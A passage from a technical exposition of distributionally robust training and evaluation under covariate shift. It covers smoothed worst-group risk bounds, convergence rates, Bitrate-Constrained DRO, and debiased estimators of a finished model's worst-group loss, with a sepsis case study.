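$$\mathbb{E}[h(X)(\ell-\eta)] = \mathbb{E}[h(X)(\mu(X)-\eta)].$$

The right side is highest when $h$ is 1 wherever $\mu(x)$ is above the threshold and 0 elsewhere. This gives the *variational form*:

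$$\mathbb{E}[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+] = \sup_{h:\,\mathcal{X}\to[0,1]} \mathbb{E}[h(X)(\ell-\eta)].$$

The right side contains only losses and weights, so a sample average can replace the expectation. The supremum is now the difficulty, because if every input in the sample occurs once, $h$ can be 1 on exactly the examples with losses above $\eta$, and the sample version equals the joint estimate. A lower estimate requires limiting the choice of $h$.

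### Three families of weight functions

Duchi and colleagues compare three limits. The *kernel* family consists of weighted sums of smooth bumps centred on the data points, with values between 0 and 1 and a cap $R$ on a measure of roughness. The *bounded Hölder* family also has values between 0 and 1, but limits how fast the weight can change with distance:

$$|h(x)-h(x')| \le L^{p-1}\,\|x-x'\|^{p-1}, \qquad 1 < p \le 2.$$

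At $p=2$ this is the Lipschitz condition with slope $L$. Smaller values of $p$ allow sharper changes over short distances.

Both families contain only some of the functions with values between 0 and 1, so the supremum over either one is a lower bound on the marginal value. A group with a sharp boundary can therefore have a higher loss than the bound. The Lipschitz bound does cover every group of size at least $\alpha$ whose density ratio has a slope of at most $L/\alpha$. It would cover a group whose members become gradually more common with age, but not the group of everyone over 60, whose density ratio jumps at 60.

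The *$L^p$ Hölder* family limits changes in the weights in the same way, but it caps the average of their $p$th powers instead of capping each weight at 1. It gives an upper bound on the marginal value if the conditional risk is smooth. Duchi and colleagues chose it for their method, and in a small simulation it did best when the test groups were smaller than those assumed in training.

The kernel family also has a convex training problem, with a penalty that depends on $R$. In the *Operations Research* version, the penalty shrinks as $R$ grows. This must be a mistake, because a larger $R$ allows rougher weights and should increase the penalty for smoothing. In an earlier version, *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts* by Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, the penalty correctly grows with $R$.

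### From a tail mean to a tail norm

The weight function that attains the supremum in the variational form jumps from 0 to 1 where the conditional risk crosses the threshold. No smooth family contains such a function. Duchi and colleagues therefore replace the average excess with a larger quantity, whose best weights are smooth. For $p$ between 1 and 2, let

$$T_p(\eta) = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

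This $L^p$ norm is never below the average excess, so the new objective

$$\mathcal{S}_p(\theta) = \inf_\eta\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,T_p(\eta)\Big\}$$

is an upper bound on the marginal value. With $q = p/(p-1)$, the norm has its own variational form,

$$T_p(\eta) = \sup_h\big\{\mathbb{E}[h(X)(\ell-\eta)] \;:\; h \ge 0,\; \mathbb{E}[h(X)^q] \le 1\big\},$$

and the best weights are

$$h^\star(x) = \frac{(\mu(x)-\eta)_+^{p-1}}{T_p(\eta)^{p-1}}.$$

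At $p=2$ the weight is proportional to the excess, the amount by which an input's conditional risk exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, an input with a conditional risk of 0.3 gets twice the weight of one with a risk of 0.2, and inputs at the threshold get none. Because the weight rises gradually from zero, $h^\star$ has slope at most $L/T_2(\eta)$ if the conditional risk has slope at most $L$. As $p$ approaches 1, the norm approaches the average excess and the weights approach a jump at the threshold.

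The upper bound can be well above the marginal value, partly because of the factor $1/\alpha$. As with the larger sets of joint shifts described earlier, the smaller factor $\alpha^{-1/p}$ is enough to cover every group of size $\alpha$. The factor $1/\alpha$ covers all groups down to size $\alpha^p$, which is 1% of the population at $\alpha = 0.1$ and $p = 2$.

The table shows these bounds at $\alpha = 0.2$ for the two classifiers from the earlier comparison, which both have an average error of 5%.

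| Value at $\alpha = 0.2$ | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated on a tenth of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal value | 5% | 17% |
| $L^2$ bound with factor $\alpha^{-1/2}$ | 5% | 23% |
| $L^2$ bound with factor $1/\alpha$ | 5% | 32% |
| Joint counterpart of the $L^2$ bound, factor $1/\alpha$ | 100% | 100% |

The $L^2$ bound is exact when every input has the same conditional risk, because the best threshold then equals that risk and the excess is zero. For the other classifier, the bound is nearly twice the marginal value, but it still distinguishes the two classifiers, unlike the joint version.

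### Why the weights can stay smooth

The slope $L/T_2(\eta)$ is unbounded if the tail norm can be arbitrarily small, so Duchi and colleagues introduce a *smoothing level* $\varepsilon > 0$ and consider two cases.

If $T_p(\eta)^{p-1} \ge \varepsilon$, the best weights satisfy the Hölder condition with constant $L^{p-1}/\varepsilon$, so restricting the supremum to such weights still gives exactly $T_p(\eta)$. If $T_p(\eta)^{p-1} < \varepsilon$, then $T_p(\eta) < \varepsilon^{q-1}$, because $q-1 = 1/(p-1)$. In both cases, the larger of the restricted supremum and $\varepsilon^{q-1}$ is an upper bound on $T_p(\eta)$ and exceeds it by at most $\varepsilon^{q-1}$.

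The argument assumes that the conditional risk is Lipschitz at every input for every model under consideration. The error theorem below also requires the loss to be jointly Lipschitz in the input and label. Absolute error and logistic loss suit this condition, but zero-one loss does not, because it jumps between 0 and 1.

### Moving loss between neighbours

On a sample, the restricted problem is to choose weights $h_1,\dots,h_n$ that maximize the average of $h_i(\ell_i-\eta)$ subject to

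$$h_i \ge 0, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i^q \le 1, \qquad h_i - h_j \le \frac{L^{p-1}}{\varepsilon}\|x_i-x_j\|^{p-1} \text{ for all } i,j.$$

A direct approach would have to solve this maximization again for every candidate model. Duality turns it into a minimization that an optimizer can carry out together with the search for $\theta$. Attach a multiplier $B_{ij}/n^2$, with $B_{ij} \ge 0$, to each smoothness condition and add the conditions to the objective. Collecting the terms that contain $h_i$ changes its coefficient from $\ell_i - \eta$ to $\tilde\ell_i - \eta$, where

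$$\tilde\ell_i = \ell_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (B_{ij}-B_{ji}).$$

The only conditions left on the weights are that they are nonnegative and have a capped average power. The maximum over them is the $L^p$ norm of the adjusted excess. The result is

$$\hat T(\theta,\eta) = \min_{B\ge 0}\left\{\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(\tilde\ell_i-\eta)_+^p\Big)^{1/p} + \frac{L^{p-1}}{\varepsilon n^2}\sum_{i,j}\|x_i-x_j\|^{p-1}B_{ij}\right\}.$$

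The matrix $B$ describes how to move loss between examples without changing the total loss in the sample. Entry $B_{ij}$ moves $B_{ij}/n$ units of loss from example $i$ to example $j$, with a penalty that grows with the distance between them. Moving loss from a high-loss example to a low-loss one reduces the norm.

Duchi and colleagues put a factor of $p-1$ in front of the average inside the norm. The factor should be 1, because the formula must give the ordinary $L^p$ norm when $B=0$. The error has no effect at $p=2$, where $p-1=1$.

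The trained model minimizes

$$\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\max\big\{\hat T(\theta,\eta),\; \varepsilon^{q-1}\big\}$$

over $\theta$, $\eta$ and $B$. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, the whole problem is convex.

### Three examples worked by hand

Suppose there is one feature, $p=2$ and $\alpha=0.5$. Example A is at $x=0$ with a loss of 1, B is at $x=0.1$ with a loss of 9, and C is at $x=1$ with a loss of 6. B is an outlier, perhaps with a wrong label, since its close neighbour A has a much lower loss. This example omits the floor $\varepsilon^{q-1}$, which doesn't change the comparison.

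Moving $t$ units of loss from B to A adds

$$\frac{1}{0.5}\cdot\frac{L}{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{0.1\,t}{3}$$

to the objective. If $L/\varepsilon = 2$, moving 3 units ($B_{BA} = 9$) costs 0.4. The adjusted losses are then 4, 6 and 6. With a threshold of 6, no example has an excess, so the objective is $6 + 0.4 = 6.4$.

The weights can be used to check that no other plan gives a lower objective. Minimizing over $\eta$ makes the objective equal to the highest weighted average loss, where the weights $r_i = h_i/\alpha$ average 1 and their slope is at most $L/(\varepsilon\alpha)$, which is 4 here. Weights of 0, 0.4 and 2.6 for A, B and C meet both conditions, with A and B differing by exactly the allowed $4 \cdot 0.1$. The weighted average loss is $(0.4\cdot 9 + 2.6\cdot 6)/3 = 6.4$. The plan gives the same value, so both the plan and the weights are optimal.

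| $L/\varepsilon$ | Cheapest plan | Objective | Weight of A | Weight of B (outlier) | Weight of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spread all loss evenly | 5.33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Move 3 units from B to A | 6.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 | Move 3 units from B to A | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Above 15 | Move nothing | 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

At $L=0$ there is no penalty for moving loss between examples, so every adjusted loss equals the average, 5.33. The best threshold is also 5.33, the examples have equal weight, and training is ordinary ERM. As $L$ grows without limit, the penalty drives $B$ to zero, and the objective becomes the joint one with an $L^2$ norm in place of the average excess. In the example, $B$ reaches zero once $L/\varepsilon$ exceeds 15, and the outlier then has all the weight.

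At $L/\varepsilon = 2$, training concentrates on C. This makes sense if A and B are the same kind of input, because their average loss is 5 and C's is 6. But smoothing can reduce the effect of noise only where the data are dense. C has no neighbour to offset its loss, so it would get the same large weight if its label were wrong.

The weight on C also covers only a third of the sample, although $\alpha$ is a half. This happens because of the factor $1/\alpha$, which at $p=2$ protects groups as small as a quarter of the sample.

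### How fast the error shrinks

The main guarantee, Theorem 2 of Duchi and colleagues, compares the trained model's marginal value with the lowest value of the upper bound $\mathcal{S}_p$ that any model reaches. It assumes that losses lie between 0 and $M$, that inputs and labels lie in regions whose diameters add up to at most $R$, and that there are $d > 1$ features. For any $t > 0$,

$$\mathcal{W}^{\text{marg}}_\alpha(\hat\theta) \le \min_\theta \mathcal{S}_p(\theta) + \frac{\varepsilon^{q-1}}{\alpha} + \frac{2C_\varepsilon t}{\alpha}$$

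with a probability of at least $1 - c_1\exp(-c_2 n\min\{t^{(d+1)/(p-1)}, t^2\})$, for constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ that depend on $M$, $d$ and $p$. The quantity $C_\varepsilon$ depends on $L$, $M$, $R$ and the smoothing level. At $p=2$ it is

$$C_\varepsilon = \frac{2RML^2}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{2L(2M+LR)}{\varepsilon} + L + LR.$$

The proof bounds the difference between the sample and the population for all smooth weightings at once. A weighted loss $h(x)(\ell-\eta)$ is itself a Hölder function of the input and label. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between their averages of any such function, with the Hölder constant set to 1. The distance between a sample and its population typically shrinks like $n^{-(p-1)/(d+1)}$, where $d+1$ counts the features and the label. This gives the headline rate

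$$n^{-(p-1)/(d+1)}.$$

At $p=2$, halving the error takes 8 times as much data with two features and 2,048 times as much with ten. A smaller $p$ makes $\mathcal{S}_p$ a tighter bound on the marginal value but slows convergence.

The headline rate treats $\varepsilon$ as fixed, and then the term $\varepsilon^{q-1}/\alpha$ never goes away, however large the sample. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ removes that term but raises $C_\varepsilon$, which grows like $\varepsilon^{-q}$. At $p=2$ the sum is smallest, up to constants, when

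$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,n^{-1/(d+1)}, \quad\text{so}\quad \varepsilon = n^{-1/(3(d+1))}.$$

The total error then shrinks at the rate $n^{-1/(3(d+1))}$, three times as slow in the exponent. For general $p$ the same calculation gives $n^{-(p-1)/((p+1)(d+1))}$.

| Features $d$ | $p=2$, $\varepsilon$ fixed | $p=1.5$, $\varepsilon$ fixed | $p=2$, $\varepsilon$ shrinking with $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
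| 2 | 8 times as much data | 64 times | 512 times |
| 5 | 64 times | 4,096 times | 262,144 times |
| 10 | 2,048 times | 4.2 million times | 8.6 billion times |

The constants are also large. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $M = L = R = 1$ and $p=2$, keeping the term $\varepsilon/\alpha$ at 0.05 requires $\varepsilon = 0.005$, which makes $C_\varepsilon$ about 81,000. Reducing the last term to 0.05 as well would take more than $10^{22}$ examples, even with only two features and $c_2 = 1$.

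These numbers probably result more from the proof than from the method. For a single model, a direct estimate of the conditional risk gives the rate $n^{-1/(d+2)}$, much better than the rate with a shrinking $\varepsilon$. Still, the lower bounds from the previous section show that no method relying on this kind of smoothness alone can achieve a fast rate in high dimension.

### The estimate is a safe upper bound much sooner

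The error in Theorem 2 shrinks slowly in only one direction. For a model chosen in advance, Proposition 3 shows that the true norm $T_p(\eta)$ is unlikely to exceed the estimate by much, regardless of the number of features.

The argument is short at $p=2$. Write $T$ for $T_2(\eta)$ and suppose that $T \ge \varepsilon$, since otherwise $\varepsilon$ is already an upper bound. The best weight function $h^\star$ then has slope at most $L/\varepsilon$, and it is one fixed function that does not depend on the sample. So the ordinary law of large numbers applies to it, and with high probability

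$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i h^\star(x_i)(\ell_i-\eta) \ge T - \frac{cM^2}{T\sqrt n}, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h^\star(x_i)^2 \le 1 + \frac{cM^2}{T^2\sqrt n},$$

where $c$ depends only on the confidence level. Dividing $h^\star$ by the square root of the last quantity makes it satisfy all the conditions of the sample problem. The estimate $\hat T$ is a maximum over all weights that satisfy them, so it is at least the average that these particular weights give. Rearranging, and using $T \ge \varepsilon$,

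$$T \le \max\left\{\varepsilon,\; \hat T + \frac{c'M^2}{\varepsilon\sqrt n}\right\}.$$

With $\varepsilon = Mn^{-1/4}$, both error terms are of order $Mn^{-1/4}$. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data with any number of features. (Proposition 3 as printed multiplies $\hat T$ by a factor that does not approach 1 at this choice of $\varepsilon$. The factor is harmless, because if $\hat T$ is at least $T$ there is nothing to prove, and if it is smaller the factor adds only another term of order $M^2/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$.)

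The same reasoning cannot rule out that $\hat T$ is much too high, because doing so requires controlling every smooth weighting at once, including those that happen to favour examples with unlucky labels. With more features there are many more such weightings, so the rate depends on $d$ again.

The error is usually smaller than $n^{-1/4}$ when the tail norm is well above zero, because the extra term is then of order $M^2/(T\sqrt n)$. The error shrinks more slowly with $n$ for a model with nearly the same risk everywhere, because the best threshold then leaves almost no excess. The factor $1/\alpha$ also makes the error larger in that case. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a million examples and losses between 0 and 1, $n^{-1/4}/\alpha$ is about 0.3, ignoring the constant.

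In their experiments, Duchi and colleagues saw low worst-case losses even with many features, which the slow rate does not predict. They conjecture that the one-sided result is the reason. Training minimizes a quantity that is unlikely to be far below the true risk, so a model with a low objective probably has low loss on every large group. Overestimating the risk does little harm if the error is similar for all models.

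This can only be part of the explanation, because the joint objective is also a safe upper bound. Any advantage over joint training must come from the smoothing, which does less as the number of features grows. Among 10,000 points spread evenly over a unit square, the nearest neighbour is typically about 0.005 away. In a ten-dimensional unit cube it is at least 0.35 away, so the penalty for moving loss there is some 70 times as large. If the penalty is too large, the best plan is $B=0$, which gives the joint objective. For the method to help with many features, the data must lie close to a lower-dimensional shape, or the modeller must use a small value of $L/\varepsilon$. If that value is below the true slope, the penalty is too small and the estimate may no longer be an upper bound.

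### What the method costs

The matrix $B$ has $n^2$ entries, which makes 25 million variables in one of the simulations, with 5,000 examples. At 8 bytes per entry, it takes 800 megabytes with 10,000 examples and 8 terabytes with a million. Training also needs the distance between every pair of examples. Duchi and colleagues optimize $\theta$, $\eta$ and $B$ together by gradient descent, and their datasets have at most a few thousand examples.

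Because $\hat T$ is a minimum over $B$, restricting $B$ cannot lower it, so the result is still a valid upper bound. For 10,000 examples, allowing moves only between each example and its 20 nearest neighbours would reduce the 100 million entries to at most 400,000, counting moves in both directions. The bound would be somewhat looser and closer to the joint objective.

The modeller also has to choose several settings. Duchi and colleagues treat $L/\varepsilon$ as a single number and tune it on held-out data, which in their simulations consists of 1,000 inputs with 100 labels each. Without repeated labels, a modeller cannot tell from held-out losses which setting has the lowest marginal value, and has to compare settings on a few named groups or on the joint value instead.

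$L$ also depends on the units of the features. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars makes people with different incomes a thousand times closer on that feature, which changes which examples count as neighbours. For pictures or text, the distance has to come from a learned representation, so the smoothness assumption is about that representation.

The smallest group that training protects depends on the norm as well as on $\alpha$. At $p=2$ the objective covers groups down to $\alpha^2$, so training at $\alpha = 0.3$ protects groups as small as 9%. Duchi and colleagues often train at 0.3 and test on much smaller groups, so a modeller who copies their settings could mistake 0.3 for the size of the smallest group that the training affects.

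### Simple groups instead of smooth ones

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) starts from the same variational form but limits the weights by how simple they are. The modeller fixes a probability distribution $\pi$ over weight functions before seeing the data. A weight function is admissible if it is the average of functions drawn from a distribution whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi$ is at most $\gamma$. With a small $\gamma$, only weightings that take few bits to describe relative to $\pi$ are admissible. In Waterbirds, the group of land birds on water has a short description, unlike a scattered collection of mislabelled pictures.

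In practice, a small second neural network assigns the weights. It takes the label and the features from the main network's last layer, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Its training raises the weights of examples with losses above $\eta$ and lowers the others, with a penalty for complexity. The two networks train in turn without a matrix of pairs, so the method can handle large image collections. But the problem is no longer convex, and different training runs may reach different solutions.

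For losses between 0 and $M$ and a model with $k$ parameters, the trained model's worst-group risk over the admissible weightings exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times

$$\frac{M}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma + \log(1/\delta) + (k+1)\log(L^2n/\gamma) + \log n}{2n-1}}$$

with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Here $L$ is the slope of the loss. The number of input features doesn't appear in the exponent, and halving the error takes about four times as much data. The bound is still of little use for large networks, because $k$ is then in the millions. With 100 parameters, a million examples, $\gamma = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ it is about 0.24 for $M = L = 1$, before the constant.

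The guarantee with this faster rate covers only groups with a short description, so it may not cover the worst group of inputs. The weights may also depend on the label, so the value can be above or below the marginal value. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* also bounds how overly pessimistic the result can be, but unless $\gamma$ is much smaller than $1/\log n$, the bound is close to $M/\alpha$, which is more than the whole range of the loss.

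Its case against smooth weights is that the kernel and Hölder families grow with the data and remain large enough to put weight on mislabelled or merely difficult examples. In the three-point example, this happens at high values of $L/\varepsilon$, where the outlier gets most of the weight. However, a smoothness limit can protect an irregular region of the inputs that has no short description. The choice depends on whether the modeller finds it more plausible that risk changes gradually or that the neglected group is easy to describe.

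An ordering can also limit the weights. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) studies weights that are isotonic, meaning that they never decrease along a given order. Suppose the weights never decrease with age. At any fixed threshold, the worst weighting then includes everyone above some age and no one else. A sample of $n$ people has at most $n+1$ such groups, so one can check them all without a slope $L$ or a matrix $B$. However, the modeller must know the right ordering beforehand.

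*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that robust optimization needs more data as the set of shifts becomes more complex, and that the bounds are vacuous unless that set is restricted in advance. It also mentions an alternative, making the predictor accurate at every input. If a predictor of a numerical label is within $e$ of the true average label at every input, its expected squared error exceeds the unavoidable noise by at most $e^2$ in every group of inputs, however small. This requires no minimum group size and no search for the worst weights, but accuracy at every input again depends on strong assumptions about the function being learned.

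## Checking a finished model

Measuring a finished model's performance on its worst group is easier than training a model to do well there. Training has to compare many candidate models, each with its own conditional risk, while checking a finished model requires estimating only one. The check uses only the model's losses on new data, so it works for a neural network of any size and doesn't need the matrix of $n^2$ variables in the training method of Duchi and colleagues. Li and colleagues add that worst-case training breaks down for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. Losses on new data are still informative for these networks.

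### Regress, take the tail, correct

For groups defined by chosen attributes $Z$, the guarantee is the CVaR of $\mu(Z)$, where $\mu(z)$ is the model's expected loss on people with attributes $z$. The method estimates this guarantee in four steps.

1. Split the data into $K$ equal parts, called folds, and set one aside.
2. On the other folds, fit a regression $\hat\mu$ that predicts each person's loss from $Z$. Any regression method will do. Also find the cutoff $\hat q$ that a share $\alpha$ of the fitted values exceed. The cutoff needs only attributes, so cheap unlabelled records can help.
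3. On the $m$ people set aside, compute the estimate below.
4. Repeat with each fold in turn and average the $K$ estimates.

The estimate is the tail average of the fitted values plus a correction:

$$\hat\omega = \inf_\eta\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_i(\hat\mu(Z_i)-\eta)_+\Big\} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \hat\tau(Z_i)\,\big(\ell_i-\hat\mu(Z_i)\big).$$

The weight $\hat\tau(z)$ is $1/\alpha$ if $\hat\mu(z) \ge \hat q$ and 0 otherwise. It estimates the density ratio of the worst group.

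The correction comes from asking how an error in the regression changes the tail average. Let $\tau$ be the true worst group's density ratio, so that the target is $\mathbb{E}[\tau(Z)\mu(Z)]$. Replacing $\mu$ by $\hat\mu$ changes the values inside the worst group and also changes who belongs to it. The change in membership has no first-order effect, because the people who enter or leave have risks close to the threshold and swapping them barely moves the average. To first order, therefore,

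$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat\mu) - \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mu) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\tau(Z)\,(\hat\mu(Z)-\mu(Z))\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\tau(Z)\,(\hat\mu(Z)-\ell)\big].$$

The equality holds because the average loss among people with the same attributes is $\mu(Z)$. The right side contains only the observable loss, so we can estimate it from the data after replacing $\tau$ with $\hat\tau$. Subtracting that estimate gives the correction.

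If the cutoff selects exactly a share $\alpha$ of the fold, the fitted values in the formula cancel, and $\hat\omega$ is the average held-out loss of the people the regression ranked worst. As with the lower limit described earlier, the only remaining error comes from picking the wrong group, which makes the estimate too low on average.

That error is small when the regression is accurate. If every fitted value is within $\delta$ of the truth, anyone wrongly included or excluded has a true risk within $2\delta$ of the threshold. If $f$ is the density of risks near the threshold, the total shortfall is at most $4f\delta^2/\alpha$. The uncorrected tail average can be off by as much as $\delta$. Halving $\delta$ therefore halves the limit on the uncorrected error and quarters the limit on the corrected one.

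### Four regressions that go wrong

Suppose a population is split evenly among five districts and $\alpha = 0.2$. The table shows error rates in per cent and ignores sampling noise.

| Fault in the regression | True risk by district | Fitted risk | Uncorrected | Corrected | True worst-group value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls values towards the average | 2, 4, 6, 8, 30 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
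| Mistakes noise for risk | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Ranks two districts wrongly | 2, 4, 6, 28, 30 | 6, 8, 10, 24, 22 | 24 | 28 | 30 |
| Ignores an attribute that matters | 50 for a tenth of each district, 0 for the rest | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

In the top row, held-out residents of the fifth district have an error rate of 30%, but the fitted rate is 20%, so the correction adds 10 points. This fault is common because most regression methods deliberately shrink extreme values. The correction also removes the false alarm in the second row, but it can do nothing in the last row, where the fitted values are right on average in every district and the selected people do no worse than anyone else.

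### Why the error can shrink like $1/\sqrt n$

Li and colleagues prove that $\sqrt n$ times the estimation error approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and variance

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\alpha^2}\mathrm{Var}\big((\mu(Z)-q)_+\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(\tau(Z)(\ell-\mu(Z))\big),$$

where $q$ is the true threshold. The data also supply an estimate $\hat\sigma$, so $\hat\omega \pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma/\sqrt n$ is an approximate 95% interval. For a worst tenth whose members all have an error rate near 30%, the second term is about $0.21/0.1 = 2.1$. With 10,000 examples and little variation in risk inside the group, the interval is about 2.8 points either side, the same as for an ordinary average over the 1,000 people in the group.

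The previous sections gave much slower rates for the marginal value, even for one fixed model, because they allowed hard populations that this theorem excludes by assumption. The theorem requires the errors of $\hat\mu$ and $\hat q$ to shrink faster than $n^{-1/3}$, and for $\hat\mu$ this must hold at essentially every value of $Z$. It also requires the risks to have a positive, bounded density at the threshold, so that they don't cluster there.

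The regression must converge faster than $n^{-1/3}$, which is a strict requirement. The standard error rate for a function of $d$ attributes with $s$ derivatives is about $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$, which is faster than $n^{-1/3}$ only if $s > d$. A Lipschitz risk ($s=1$) just misses this condition with one attribute, and ten attributes would require more than ten derivatives. The $\delta^2$ argument above suggests that $n^{-1/4}$ might be enough, which would relax the condition to $s > d/2$. Either way, the theorem suits problems with few attributes, or a risk with a simple form such as a weighted sum. The example of the two populations showed that no test on the sample can confirm the assumption. If it fails, the interval can be narrow and centred on the wrong value.

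The density condition fails when the attributes are categories such as race and age band, because the risk then takes only a few values and the threshold usually falls inside one category. It also fails when the model's risk is the same for everybody, but then the group's identity doesn't matter and the corrected estimate is still right.

For a finite sample, Li and colleagues give two further bounds, for losses between 0 and $B$. One depends on the complexity of the class of regressions. If the class has VC dimension $v$, the error on a fold is at most of order

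$$\frac{B}{\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v\log(n/v)}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{K\log(2/\delta)}{n}}\right) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\,\|\bar\mu-\mu\|_{L^2},$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the best regression in the class and $\delta$ now sets the confidence level. The last term is the distance between that best regression and the truth, and more data will not reduce it.

For deep networks $v$ is enormous, so the other bound replaces complexity with a measured quantity. Let $\Delta(\cdot)$ be the mean squared error of a regression in predicting held-out losses. With probability at least $1-5\delta$ (the theorem has $1-3\delta$, but its proof gives this), the error is at most

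$$\frac{2}{\alpha}\left(\sqrt{[\Delta(\hat\mu)-\Delta(\bar\mu)]_+} + \|\bar\mu-\mu\|_{L^2} + CB\Big(\frac{2K\log(2/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right).$$

The bound doesn't include the number of attributes, but it is weak as a numerical guarantee. With $C=1$, $\alpha = 0.1$, two folds, 95% confidence and 100,000 examples, the last term alone is 2.4 times the range of the loss. Reducing it to a tenth of the range would take about 34 billion examples. The other terms can't be observed directly. Li and colleagues suggest replacing $\Delta(\bar\mu)$ with the lowest held-out error that any regression in the class could reach. A large network could match the held-out losses exactly, which would make that minimum zero and leave all the label noise in the bound. For a classifier with a 5% error rate at every input, the noise contributes $20\sqrt{0.0475} \approx 4.4$, far above the maximum loss of 1.

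These finite-sample bounds show no benefit from the correction. In the 2021 conference version, Li and colleagues used the uncorrected tail average and proved bounds with a leading factor of $1/\alpha$. The newer bounds have $2/\alpha$ instead because their proof bounds the correction separately. The benefit appears only in the limit theorem, which the 2021 version lacked.

### Estimating the smallest acceptable group

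The certificate $\alpha^\star$ is the smallest group size at which the worst-group loss stays within an acceptable level. To estimate it, Li and colleagues compute the tail average of the fitted values at different group sizes and find the size where it meets that level. The tail average never rises as $\alpha$ grows, so bisection finds this size quickly.

This estimate leaves out the correction, so it is vulnerable to shrinkage. Suppose an error rate of 20% is acceptable in the top row of the table. The true $\alpha^\star$ is about 0.37, because a group containing the whole fifth district must be that large before people from better districts bring its error rate down from 30% to 20%. The fitted values never exceed 20%, so the estimate is $\hat\alpha = 0$, which certifies every group even though a fifth of the population has an error rate of 30%. Searching over the corrected estimate would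 avoid this mistake, but that estimate may not fall steadily as $\alpha$ grows, so one would have to scan all the sizes instead of bisecting.

A modeller who cares about several group sizes can also average the worst-group values at those sizes. For example, equal weights on $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$ give the midpoint between the worst-tenth loss and the average loss.

*The s-value* (Gupta and Rothenhäusler, 2021) introduces a related statistical measure of the same name. It is based on the smallest change in a population, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that would reduce an estimated effect to zero.

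### Is the other estimator debiased?

A similar method appeared in 2021. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, estimate the threshold on the other folds too, and then plug it in:

$$\hat\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha m}\sum_i\Big[(\hat\mu_i-\hat\eta)_+ + \mathbf{1}\{\hat\mu_i\ge\hat\eta\}(\ell_i-\hat\mu_i)\Big].$$

Li and colleagues instead minimize over $\eta$ on the held-out fold. They argue that because the rival formula depends on two estimates, $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\eta$, it must be insensitive to small errors in both. They call the proof of this property incorrect and conclude that the estimator does not appear to be debiased. For example, the proof cites Danskin's theorem, a rule for differentiating the optimal value of an optimization problem, although the formula contains no optimization.

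The appendix of Subbaswamy and colleagues contains the calculation that matters. At the true risks, the derivative of the formula with respect to the threshold is

$$1 - \frac{P(\mu(Z) > \eta)}{\alpha},$$

which is zero at the true threshold because exactly a share $\alpha$ of people lie above it. The correction cancels the first-order effect of errors in $\hat\mu$, as it does for Li and colleagues. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the result doesn't depend on Danskin's theorem. If the risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\alpha = 0.2$, the true value is 0.9 and the true threshold 0.8. Using 0.85 gives 0.906 and using 0.825 gives 0.902, so halving the error in the threshold cuts the error in the result to a quarter. The two estimators therefore agree to first order, and both are debiased whenever the density condition holds.

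The objection is partly right for categorical attributes, because the formula then has a kink at the threshold and an error in $\hat\eta$ can carry over in full to the estimate. Subbaswamy and colleagues handle this case by adding random noise between 0 and $\varepsilon$ to the fitted risks. The noise gives the risks a density and changes the worst-group value by at most $\varepsilon$, which was 0.00001 in their experiment.

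Their method also covers groups that a search over a single threshold cannot find. The user names variables whose distribution must stay fixed, and the threshold becomes a function of those variables, so the worst group contains the same share $\alpha$ of people at each of their values. A hospital can then check how badly the model could perform if doctors ordered tests differently for the same patients.

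Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this on a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using 10,000 held-out emergency patients from one hospital. They held demographics and disease status fixed and let test ordering vary. The model's estimated accuracy on the worst-performing group fell as that group got smaller, and the link between having sepsis and being tested was weaker in the smaller groups. A model that relies on doctors testing selectively would do worse in a hospital that tests widely.

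The estimate was checked against a second hospital with a similar patient population, where doctors ordered the test for 23% of patients instead of 11%. In the first hospital, the worst group had that ordering rate at a size of 0.39. The estimated accuracy at that size roughly matched the model's real accuracy in the second hospital. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison, and choosing the size required knowing the second hospital's ordering rate. The worst case is also a limit, not a forecast, so the match means the real difference between the hospitals happened to be about as harmful as a shift of that size could be.

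A second model, trained to withstand changes in how doctors order tests, did significantly better than the first in worst groups containing a tenth of patients or fewer. The first model beat qSOFA, a simple bedside score that doctors already use, on its own worst groups of every size.

### Simulated data and warfarin doses

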